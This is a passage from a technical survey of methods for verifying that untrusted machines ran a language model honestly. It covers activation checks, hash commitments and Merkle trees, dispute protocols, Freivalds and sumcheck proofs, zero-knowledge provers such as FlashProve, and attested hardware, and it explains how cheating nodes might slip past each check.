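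Missed attacks did little harm to the trained model in most of the activation tests, and the designers prove that, under certain assumptions, the harm is limited by the size of the deviations the check allows. This is a reasonable standard for training, which averages over a huge number of examples, but a user who asks one question doesn't benefit from that averaging.

Running averages are also harder to use for inference because prompts vary so much. A training batch mixes many texts, so its average activations resemble those of other batches. A single request might be a line of code or a page of Portuguese, and its activations can be far from the average even when the node has computed them correctly. If two tokens' activations have the same length and are at right angles, the relative distance between them is 141%, while rounding errors are usually well under 1%. A tolerance wide enough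 for ordinary variation between prompts would therefore miss a change of precision. It might also miss a node that reuses activations from someone else's request, since these look as typical as the correct ones. The method could still serve as a first filter for zeros and random numbers, since it takes little compute.

### Wrong models and small deliberate changes

Most of these experiments test for a wrong model, a hidden prompt or reduced precision. Such changes affect nearly every token, so the evidence accumulates as the checker examines more tokens. A saboteur can instead compute everything correctly and then make a small change to one token's activation. The 16 tokens in the DiFR result came from batches in which every token was affected, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would detect a single altered token in an answer.

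A deliberate change can also do much more than a rounding error of the same size. Suppose the fifth node wants to make one word more likely than another. The gap between the two words' scores depends on the activation's component along one particular direction. A rounding error points in a random direction among BLOOM's 14,336 dimensions, so typically only about 1/√14,336 of its length, or 1/120, lies along the one that matters. The saboteur can put the whole change there. If rounding normally moves the gap by 0.01, a deliberate change of equal length moves it by about 1.2, which more than triples the odds of the chosen word. (This ignores the final normalisation step.)

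TOPLOC would miss this change if the saboteur didn't alter the largest entries. A secret random projection covers every direction, but it can't distinguish the change from rounding if both have the same length. Comparing the full arrays by relative distance has the same limit.

VeriLLM's security proof doesn't cover this case either. Wang and colleagues assume that honest results fall within a certain distance of the true one, and that a dishonest result almost never comes within three times that distance. The second assumption is plausible for a node that skips the computation and guesses. But a saboteur who has done the computation knows the correct activation to within rounding and can choose how far to deviate from it.

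## Commitments, disputes and naming the faulty node

A client can replay part of a node's work only if it has a reliable record of that work. Petals clients hold some of this record, but the outputs of a stage's inner layers never leave the node. If the client later asks for one of those outputs, the node can make up an array to fit the request. Commitments prevent this by making the node fix its data before it learns what the client will ask for.

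### Binding and hiding

To commit to some data m, a node picks a random number r and publishes C = H(r, m), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. To open the commitment, it reveals r and m, and the client recomputes the hash and compares it with C. A commitment has two properties:

- **Binding:** nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data, m and m′, and random numbers r and r′ such that H(r, m) = H(r′, m′). The node therefore cannot open C as anything other than m.
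- **Hiding:** given any two pieces of data and a commitment to one of them, someone who doesn't know r cannot feasibly tell which one it is.

Binding depends on the hash function, and hiding depends on r. If the node left out r, an outsider could test a guess at a request's prompt by running the model on it, hashing the activations and looking for a match. This would work wherever machines produce identical bits. A client that already knows the prompt has less need for hiding.

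Neither property depends on whether m is correct. A node that skipped all its layers can commit to an array of zeros and still produce a valid opening. The opening shows only that the revealed values match the ones the node committed to. To check that those values are correct, the client also needs a replay, an algebraic check on the matrix products or a proof of execution.

### A Merkle tree over eight chunks

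Opening a single hash means revealing everything that went into it. A Merkle tree lets the node open one part at a time. Suppose the node splits its activations into eight chunks, a₁ to a₈. It hashes each chunk to get h₁ to h₈, then combines the hashes in pairs:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The node computes 15 hashes and publishes only the root. To open the third chunk, it sends a₃ and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The client hashes a₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and uses h₅₋₈ to compute the root. If the result matches the published root, a₃ is the chunk the node committed to. The order of the pairs also fixes each chunk's position, so the node cannot pass off the fifth chunk as the third.

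Doubling the number of chunks adds only one hash to each opening. An opening needs ten hashes in a tree with 1,024 chunks and twenty in a tree with about a million. To keep the hashes from revealing what the chunks contain, the node can attach a separate random number to each chunk before hashing it.

### Why the node must commit first

Suppose a node hosts 14 layers and the client checks one at random by running it on its recorded input and comparing the result with its recorded output. If the node knows in advance that the client will check layer 6, it can make up an input for that layer, run it honestly and skip the other 13. If the node has to commit to every layer's input and output before it learns which layer will be checked, it can't adjust them afterward, and a node that ran only one layer would pass just one time in 14.

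A node that skipped only one layer would still pass 13 times in 14. In general, if b of M committed steps are false and the client checks s of them at random, the client misses all the false ones with probability

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In its largest test, *Seal, Then Sample* splits a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 chunks. The checker always examines the two that touch the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161 at random. It catches a single false chunk 1.9% of the time, and would need 160 such audits of a node that cheated in this way every time to reach a 95% chance.

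If a node makes up one activation between two honestly computed chunks, the false activation matches neither the first chunk's output nor the second chunk's input. Having two mismatches instead of one doubles the chance of detection with three random checks, to about 3.7%. But the node can avoid the second mismatch by honestly computing everything that follows from the false activation. A saboteur would do this anyway so that the change affects the answer.

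The challenge also has to come from outside the node. A protocol could send one fewer message by calculating the challenge from the root, but then the node could try false records until it found one whose challenge missed the false part. On GPT-2, a small older model, *Seal, Then Sample* measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. Even if each challenge had a 99% chance of hitting the false part, the node would need only about 100 attempts, or 1.25 seconds.

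The client can avoid this by sending a fresh random number after it receives the root, or by using a public random number published later. It must accept only one root per request, because a node that registered several could wait for the challenge and then choose the root most likely to pass. It must also treat a refusal to open the commitment as a failure, because otherwise a node could disconnect whenever a challenge would expose it.

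Several other systems also collect commitments before revealing what they will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server sends a commitment to its logits with every answer, and the auditor reveals that a request was a test only after receiving the commitment. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to features extracted from its activations before the checker sends its query. In VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues apply the rule to verifiers too. Each verifier commits to its recomputed activations before the system draws the positions to compare, so a lazy verifier cannot wait for the others' values and copy them.

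### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check individual numbers instead of whole layers. Their protocol has these steps:

1. A trusted party publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights.
2. The server runs the model and returns the answer with a root of all its activations.
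3. The client sends a random number. This selects one number in the output, then one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each number on this path, the server opens the number itself, all the numbers that fed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The client recomputes each number on the path and rejects the answer if any of them doesn't match.

In a simple network, the client's calculation at each step is

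aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the number on the path, the aᵢ are the numbers that fed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function.

The client follows a path instead of checking scattered numbers because related models differ little in their early layers. A random check of those layers would often pass even if the server had used the wrong model. The path also ties the output to the input, which the client knows.

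Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the check could tell the chat version of Llama-2-7B from its base model. They measured how far the base model's activations were from those the chat model's weights would give. The average gap grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Rounding errors on a GPU running the correct model must stay well below these gaps for the check to work.

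They also tried to forge records, and the attacks they tried failed, though others might succeed. One attack used gradient descent to look for activations that would pass, but the gap never fell below 0.37 across about 3.5 million paths. Another swapped the most and least likely tokens in the true model's output and adjusted the activations to match, and the smallest gap was 0.031.

On a single consumer graphics card, the method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 12.4 milliseconds to check, while the proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model.

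This method is weak against small changes because each path covers very few numbers. If a saboteur changes a single number in a layer of 4,096 and computes everything after it correctly, a random path finds the change with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096. The client would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it, and rerunning the model would then be just as practical. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave protecting language-model inference against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. They have much stronger evidence that the method catches a server that substitutes another model.

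### CommitLLM

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* is a protocol for a provider that runs a whole open model. The provider answers on its GPU as usual and returns a compact receipt that commits the provider to a record of the computation. The provider reveals parts of this record only if the client challenges the answer. The client then checks those parts on a CPU against the committed weights, the agreed configuration, the conversation state and the rule for choosing tokens.

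The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed CommitLLM with the software company LambdaClass, reports that recording adds 12% to 14% to the provider's work. A routine audit of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, so auditing a 200-token answer would take about a quarter of a second.

All three models in these measurements store weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Integer sums have no rounding error and give the same result in any order, so a checker can require exact equality for matrix products in this format. Models like these usually compute attention in floating point, so checks on attention need a tolerance for rounding differences. Detection also depends on how often the client issues random challenges.

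### TensorCommitments

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, use polynomials instead of hashes. The node finds a polynomial that passes through its activation values, as in TOPLOC, and publishes an encoding of the polynomial's value at a secret point. Suppose the polynomial is f(x) = x² − x + 3, which equals 5 at position 2. To open that position, the node relies on the fact that f(x) − 5 is divisible by x − 2:

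x² − x − 2 = (x − 2)(x + 1).

The node sends the value 5 and an encoding of the quotient, x + 1. The client confirms that the equation holds at the secret point without learning that point. If the node claimed the value was 6, the division would leave a remainder, and the node could not feasibly find a quotient that passed.

The actual scheme uses polynomials in several variables, which are faster to construct. Someone has to generate the secret values once and then destroy them, because anyone who knew them could open a commitment to false data.

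The node commits to the output of every block of layers. After it publishes the root, the client picks some layers, asks for random entries in them and recomputes each entry from its committed inputs and the published weights. Suppose the client picks an altered layer with probability p and checks k of its entries, and a fraction ρ of the entries are wrong by more than the tolerance. The chance of detection is at least about

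p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

With p = 50% and k = 100, this is nearly 50% if half the entries are wrong, but only 4.8% if one in a thousand is wrong.

Baser and colleagues favour the layers where they expect changes to affect the output most. A node that knows which layers these are can tamper with the others, so the client sometimes picks layers at random instead. They tested this against a node that knew the policy:

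| Audits that use the priority layers | Undetected attacks that changed the output | All undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Half | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| All | 4.0% | 100% |

A client that always checks the priority layers misses every attack by such a node, but few of these attacks change the output. The best choice of layers to check depends on whether the client mainly wants correct answers or wants to catch nodes that skip work.

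On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, Baser and colleagues' method added 98.6 milliseconds to a 10.2-second inference. The client's check took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. The method detected 96% of the attacks in the main comparison, against 83% for TOPLOC. When a node secretly used 4-bit weights, the detection rates were 90% and 62%. These percentages depend on the attacks that the researchers chose, some of which they designed to leave TOPLOC's last-layer fingerprint almost unchanged. They state that their method doesn't prove that a whole inference is correct.

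### How an honest node can look guilty

When a check fails in a split model, the client still has to find out which node caused the failure. Suppose three nodes do simple arithmetic: the first doubles its input, the second adds 3 and the third multiplies by 10. The client sends the number 5. The first node cheats and sends 11 instead of 10, while the other two work honestly:

| Node | Received | Sent | Clean reference | Correct result for the input received |
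|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 11 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Third | 14 | 140 | 130 | 140 |

If the client compares each node's output with the clean reference from an honest run of the whole chain, all three nodes look faulty. If it instead recomputes each node's step from the number that node received, only the first node fails the check.

This works only if everyone agrees on what each node received. Otherwise, the first node could claim that it sent 10 and the second node changed it to 11. To prevent this, the first node signs every boundary activation it sends, along with the request's number, its stage and the token's position. The second node signs the same activation on receipt, so it can't later claim to have had a different input. Each signature can cover a hash or a Merkle root instead of the full array.

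With both signatures, the client can settle most cases:

- If both nodes signed 11, the client replays the first stage on the original input, gets 10 and knows that the first node is at fault.
- If the first node signed two different arrays for the same token, the two signatures are enough to prove misconduct.
- If the first two nodes collude and both sign a false array, the replay still exposes the first node, because the client knows what it originally sent. They can't shift the blame to the third node, because the record of its input carries its own signature.
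- If the second node never signs, the client cannot tell whether it refused or never received anything. The client can deliver the activation itself or stop pairing these two nodes, without penalising either.

In VeriLLM, activations travel through a central scheduler, which acts as the second signer. Each node commits to its output for every token with a Merkle root and signs it, and the scheduler signs the same root before passing it on. To save time, the next node can start computing while it checks the signatures. If a signature is invalid, the scheduler stops the request and discards everything that depended on it.

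Because of the node's cache, a replay of a decoding step needs every signed input since the request began, not just the latest one.

### TOPLOC's second version

Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs from contributors, used stage-by-stage replay in a large public run in mid-2025. The run generated four million answers to reasoning problems on 1,253 GPUs, with large models such as DeepSeek-R1 split into stages across several machines. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes how the second version of TOPLOC checked the work:

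1. A checker examines the result of the last stage. If it passes, the checker accepts it as evidence that all the stages were honest, and the whole group earns its reward.
2. If it fails, the checker replays the stages in order until it finds the first faulty one. It rejects the answer, and the node responsible loses its reward.

This saves a lot of work when failures are rare, because most answers need only one check. The new version also tests how the last node sampled its tokens, whereas the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling. The checker reproduces the random numbers used in sampling, much as in DiFR's token variant.

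Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties in four million samples and calls this a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. This assumes that all 37 penalized nodes were honest, so the true rate may be lower. The figure does not measure how many dishonest nodes escaped detection. The median check took about one twenty-fifth as much work as repeating the inference.

The weak point is the assumption that a good final result means every node computed its stage honestly. If the first node secretly used 8-bit weights, it might shift the last activation by less than the check allows, and the group would pass without the checker replaying that node's stage. Stopping at the first faulty node also leaves later ones unexamined. The checker could instead go on to replay each remaining stage on the input that stage actually received, which would expose a second cheat in the same chain.

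### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A node that fails a replay may reply that the checker made the mistake. A judge could rerun the whole stage, but Yao and colleagues designed TAO so that the judge needs to examine only one operation, such as a single matrix product. A dispute has these steps:

1. The node posts a commitment to the model, the input and the output. The result becomes final if nobody objects before a deadline.
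2. A challenger who has rerun the request and found too large a difference opens a dispute.
3. The node divides the model's operations into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each part.
4. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. This means accepting everything before that part, including its input.
5. The node divides the named part again, and the two repeat the process until only one operation remains.

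Suppose a model has 1,000 operations and the node falsified number 613. If each round splits the disputed operations into two parts, the challenger first accepts operations 1 to 500 and disputes 501 to 1,000. It then narrows the dispute to 501 to 750, and next to 501 to 625. Each round leaves about half as many operations in dispute, so it takes ten rounds to isolate number 613. With ten parts per round, it would take three.

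Yao and colleagues tested models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, and disputes with two-way splits took 11 to 13 rounds. Each round covers about half as much of the model as the one before, so the challenger's total arithmetic during a dispute was only 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one run of the model.

Some blockchain systems already settle disputes about ordinary programs by a similar search. They can compare hashes because honest machines running those programs get identical results. But two honest GPUs of different types may produce results that differ in the last digit after the first operation, so a hash-based search could end there even if the real fault came much later. TAO avoids this by comparing the arrays themselves, using a measured tolerance for each operation.

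Once the dispute comes down to a single operation, the judge can calculate how much rounding error that operation could produce and reject any output outside that bound. This doesn't require trusting anyone's vote, but even with the tighter, probabilistic version of the bound, up to 2.4% of attacks on a Qwen model succeeded. If the output is within the bound, a small committee, which must have an honest majority, reruns the operation and votes using the stricter measured tolerances.

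TAO also needs someone to rerun the request, because a false result becomes final if nobody challenges it. Anchuri and colleagues describe a related protocol in which two servers run every request. If the servers disagree, a similar search identifies which one is correct, as long as at least one is honest. This guarantees a challenger but doubles the computation.

### Deviations inside the tolerance

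A dispute cannot settle whether a deviation inside the tolerance was deliberate. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5% and a node shifts its activation by 0.4% on purpose. The commitment opens correctly, both neighbours have signed the array, and the result of a replay on the right input differs by an amount that rounding could explain. In TAO, the challenger would have no faulty part to name. The signed record proves which numbers the node sent, but an honest node with an unusual GPU might have sent the same ones. Shi and colleagues found that such a deviation can still ruin an answer.

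A client might notice over many requests that a node's errors favour the same words. That would be a good reason to stop using the node, but it wouldn't prove that any particular answer had been altered. To settle a dispute over a single answer, the client needs a smaller tolerance, ideally zero, which would be possible if honest nodes produced identical bits.

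## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Whole numbers can be compared exactly, as in CommitLLM, and they also obey the rules of algebra exactly. Cryptographic proofs of inference use this algebraic property to let a client check a large computation with far less work than repeating it. Attested hardware instead has a chip report which program it ran.

### Freivalds's test for a matrix product

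In the late 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a claimed matrix product is correct. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest node returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The client picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 1):

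- Br = (11, 15), so A(Br) = (41, 93).
- Cr = (41, 94).

The results differ, so C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the client misses the error. If the client sets each entry of r to 0 or 1 with equal probability, one test catches this error half the time, and 20 independent tests would all miss it about once in a million.

Drawing the entries of r from a wider range makes a false product less likely to pass. The client picks a prime number p, draws each entry of r from 0 to p − 1, and does the arithmetic in a finite field, replacing every result with its remainder after division by p. A false product then passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. The bound holds because a false product leaves a non-zero entry in at least one row of C − AB. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one of the p possible values for the matching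 entry of r makes that row cancel to zero.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². In BLOOM, multiplying the activations of 300 tokens by a 14,336 × 14,336 weight matrix takes about 62 billion multiplications. The test takes about 214 million, 288 times fewer.

The saving disappears if the client checks each token as it arrives. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test must then combine all the rows of the weight matrix, which takes as long as multiplying the matrix by one token's vector. The client could combine the rows once with a secret r and reuse the result, as an earlier system called Slalom did, but repeated use leaks r.

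Maverick avoids a long-lived secret by checking only a few random entries of the output. This would usually miss a single wrong entry, so the client first applies an error-correcting code, which turns the output into a longer vector in which any error affects many entries. If the code spread every error over at least a tenth of the entries, 200 random checks would miss it about once in a billion times. The matching combinations of the weights don't depend on the prompt, so anyone can prepare them in advance and anyone else can verify them.

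The client repeats the remaining operations itself, including attention, since these take much less arithmetic. In Merbaum and colleagues' tests, a laptop without a separate graphics card generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run on its own.

This test used one untrusted server and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. A Petals-style node would have to send the result of every matrix product as well as its boundary activation. For 14 layers of BLOOM, that is about 7.2 MB per token at four bytes per number, compared with 28 KiB for the boundary activation alone. Maverick compresses these results, but a volunteer's home connection could still be too slow.

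### Checking a long sum in a few steps

Sumcheck reduces the amount of data that the client needs. It is a protocol in which a node convinces a client that a long sum has a certain value, without the client adding up the terms. Take the function g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, and suppose the node claims that its values for the four combinations of x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9:

1. The node adds up the terms for both values of y but leaves x open. It sends the result, g₁(x) = 7x + 1. The client confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
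2. The client picks a random value for x, say 5, and calculates g₁(5) = 36. The node now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The node sends g₂(y) = 16y + 10, and the client confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The client picks a random value for y, say 3. It calculates g(5, 3) = 58 itself and confirms that g₂(3) is also 58.

Suppose the node had claimed a total of 10. To pass the first step, it would have to send a different line, such as 8x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so for almost any random x the false line gives the wrong value. At x = 5 it gives 41 instead of 36, and 41 becomes the node's new false claim. Unless a random value in a later step happens to hide the error, the client finds the mismatch when it calculates g at the end.

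Sumcheck saves no work on a sum of four terms, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one step. An entry of a BLOOM matrix product can be a sum of 14,336 terms, which takes 14 variables once it is padded with zeros. The client can also combine all the entries of a product with random weights, as in Freivalds's test, so that one sumcheck covers the whole matrix.

The last step of the sumcheck requires two numbers: a random combination of the weights and a random combination of the activations they multiply. The node supplies the first by opening a commitment to the weights. The second combines outputs of the previous operation, so the node proves it with another sumcheck. The node repeats this backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt, which the client already has. This lets the client check every multiplication without seeing the intermediate activations.

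The client doesn't have to be online for this. The node can calculate each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, and then send the whole exchange as one file. This is unsafe for spot checks, because a cheating node can retry until it gets random numbers that let a false result pass. With a proof, that can take far more attempts than any computer could make.

### Softmax, normalisation and whole numbers

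Sumcheck works for additions and multiplications, but a transformer also needs other operations. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials and division. Normalisation, which keeps activations at a similar scale, needs a square root.

Provers often handle functions such as the exponential with a lookup argument, which proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. A table covering every 16-bit input would need 65,536 rows. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, the prover can instead split each input into two 8-bit parts and use two 256-row tables.

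For a square root, the node can supply the answer and prove that it fits. For example, the whole-number square root of 150 is 12, because 150 lies between 12² (144) and 13² (169). Even proving that one number is larger than another takes extra work, because numbers in a finite field wrap around to zero after p − 1. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that these operations add a lot of computation and memory, and that representing real numbers in a finite field can lose precision.

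Floating-point numbers don't work for these proofs because rounding breaks the exact algebra. The prover therefore multiplies each number by a scale and rounds it to an integer, so 0.37 might become 37. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so the prover has to scale the results down regularly to keep them from growing past p and wrapping around. It also has to prove that it rounded them correctly.

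The proof therefore covers a quantised model, whose numbers are rounded to fewer digits, and doesn't show that a node ran the original BF16 model. The difference between the two can be small. Merbaum and colleagues, who also use whole numbers for matrix products, measured how well Llama 4 predicted a standard text before and after quantisation, and the scores differed by 0.2%. But the agreement has to specify the whole-number version and its rounding rules. If the nodes also serve that version, an activation off by one unit fails the proof, so a saboteur cannot hide a change among rounding errors.

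### From SafetyNets to DeepProve

SafetyNets, by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), used sumcheck for small neural networks. It replaced the usual activation functions with squares to avoid the harder operations. In 2024, zkLLM added lookup methods for softmax and took around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. In 2025, zkGPT, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved an inference of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system.

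The "zk" in the names stands for "zero-knowledge", meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the data the prover wants to keep secret. This is important to a company with private weights. In a network that runs an open model, the weights are public, so the client benefits mainly from being able to check the proof quickly.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first system to prove all the tokens of an answer efficiently. It says that zkLLM concentrated on components such as softmax, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. The system proves that a finished output sequence is correct, instead of proving each generation step. It produces proofs for about 174 tokens per minute with GPT-2 and 86 with Google's Gemma 3, 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. The client needs 1 to 3.7 seconds to check the result.

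### What FlashProve proves

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that works with a far larger model. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which shares its name with Merbaum and colleagues' system. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, because each of its expert layers routes the token to one of 128 specialised blocks. FlashProve proves the computation only for the blocks that ran, and also proves that they were the correct blocks.

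With FlashProve, a provider first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). For each request, the provider records the computation and produces an 18.78 MB proof. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking the proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one.

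The prover ran on one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of RAM. It used a published 4-bit version of the weights, converted to integers. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, gives times of about 58 seconds for a single proof and about 223 seconds for a batch of 24. Each request had 1,024 tokens, so the batch rate was about 110 tokens per second.

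That rate includes prompt tokens as well as reply tokens. In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token and showed that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. Proving every token of a reply did not take measurably longer, and the rate for reply tokens alone was about 39 per second.

Anthropic compared proving with vLLM running an 8-bit floating-point version of the same model on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM's prefill of the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. The baseline excludes decoding, which takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio would be lower if the provider had generated a long answer.

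The progress since earlier work is still large. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token pass through the same model, and the 93.6 GB proof took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a single DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, so part of the difference comes from hardware.

FlashProve has several limits that matter to a client:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens.
- The provider answers first and proves later, so a user may act on a false answer before the proof fails.
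- The provider may serve the model with different arithmetic from the prover's. 孙 lists this among the system's limits. If two tokens are nearly tied, an honest answer could then differ from the one that the whole-number model gives.
- A proof that a token scored highest suits greedy decoding. A Petals client draws its own tokens, so it would need a proof that the last activation is correct.

A bug in the checking program could also let a false proof through. Anthropic's team therefore proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The reference verifier agreed with the faster verifier meant for everyday use on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that someone still has to check by hand that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

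Anthropic calls its FlashProve work "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The gap between proving and running a model has been closing for about two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois and calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

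### Proving only a sample of requests

*IMMACULATE* reduces the work by requiring proofs only for an auditor's disguised test requests, after the server has committed to its token scores. The formula for canaries also gives the number of audits needed. If a server cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it. A service that handles billions of requests a day could easily produce that many proofs, and the measured loss of throughput was about 1%.

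The server doesn't have to use whole numbers for normal inference. It commits to the full-precision model in advance, and the proof shows how far the server's scores are from that model's on the same tokens. Rounding produces a stable spread of small distances, while a different model or a lower precision produces larger ones.

This brings back the weaknesses of tolerances and sampling. The designers assume a provider that wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it cheated on only 1%, the example would need 30,000 audits.

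### Joining the proofs of five nodes

In a pipeline, each node could prove its own stage. Commitments to the boundary activations would join the proofs together:

1. The agreement lists a commitment to the weights of each stage.
2. Each node commits to its input and output for the whole request.
3. After the answer is finished, each node proves that the agreed weights turn its committed input into its committed output.
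4. The client checks all five proofs. It also checks that each node's input commitment matches the previous node's output commitment, and that the two ends match the vectors it sent and the activations it received.

This lets the client identify a faulty node, because a node that computed its stage wrongly cannot produce a valid proof. Nodes can't get around this by colluding, so the client doesn't need any of them to be honest.

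Because of the cache, step 3 has to cover the whole request. The nodes also have to send the exact integers that appear in the proofs. If they served the model in BF16 but proved it in integer arithmetic, the boundary activations would differ slightly and the commitments wouldn't match.

Published results support parts of this design. *NANOZK* comes closest, with a separate constant-size proof for each layer, but it is meant for customers of a company's API, where one provider runs every layer. FlashProve also assumes one prover. DeepProve can divide proving among several machines, which raised its throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduced the memory each machine needed. This shows that provers can share the work, but not that strangers' machines can each prove a stage in a way that reliably identifies which machine is at fault.

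### Two servers that don't collude

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) avoids computationally intensive proofs by using two servers. Either server may cheat, but they must not work together. Neither learns anything about the client's request, and the client can verify the result with information the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

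A client can hide data from two servers with a standard method that splits each number into two random-looking parts. To hide 7, for example, the client could send 52 to one server and −45 to the other. If the model multiplies by 3, the servers return 156 and −135, which add up to the right answer, 21. In practice the client uses a finite field, so that each part on its own is completely random. The servers can compute matrix products directly on the parts, but other operations need more steps.

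Gupta and colleagues' protocol requires no computation from the servers beyond running the original model. It is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the two-party system that Pal and colleagues used for their sentinel tests, even though SIGMA doesn't verify the result. A client can use the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 179 MB of local storage, instead of the 140 GB it would need to run the model locally.

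The condition that the servers don't collude is harder to meet in a peer-to-peer network than between two competing companies. If one operator secretly runs 30% of the machines and the client picks two at random, both belong to that operator 9% of the time. The protocol's guarantees don't cover this case. A client could reduce the risk by choosing one machine from an operator it knows.

### What attested hardware shows

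Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how companies use this to protect prompts, and a client can use it for integrity too:

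1. The node starts the agreed program in the protected area, and the hardware calculates a hash of it.
2. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the node can't reuse an old attestation.
3. The hardware signs the hash, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published program.
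5. The program signs each boundary activation with its own key.

Unlike an ordinary signature, this one also shows which program produced the activation, as long as the program never reveals its key. The program must also check the hash of its weight file, because otherwise the owner could give it the wrong weights.

Attestation takes far less computing power than a proof. *IMMACULATE* cites a slowdown of about 20% on an H100. Attestation also covers every request, so it works against a saboteur who tampers with only one answer. The program can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic at full precision.

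With attested hardware, the client has to trust the company that designed the chip and issued its keys. The client also has to trust the program, because a hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. In November 2026, an attacker exploited such bugs at NEAR AI, which offers protected inference. NEAR AI's attested software included SGLang, whose administrative functions had no password. According to Miller, the attacker reached them through a second bug and ran malicious code inside the protected area.

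Protection can also fail because an operator hasn't switched it on. In a breach that month at Phala, another provider of protected inference, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A client therefore has to reject any attestation that permits such a mode and check that its request goes to the attested program.

Outside reviews help only partly. Volunteers who inspected NEAR AI's software before the attack noticed the missing password but not the two flaws the attacker used. Miller found only one professional audit of the software involved, a 2025 review of a component that several providers share.

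Physical access is a bigger concern in a volunteer network than in a data centre because the potential cheat owns the machine and can open it, attach equipment and spend months trying to extract its signing key. With one stolen key, the cheat could produce false attestations for any program. Attestation also does not detect silent hardware faults, which a proof of execution would expose.

Most volunteers couldn't join a peer-to-peer network that required hardware attestation. Protected inference on a GPU needs both a suitable CPU and one of the Nvidia GPUs that support it, such as the H100. Ordinary home graphics cards, which peer-to-peer systems were meant to use, generally don't support it.

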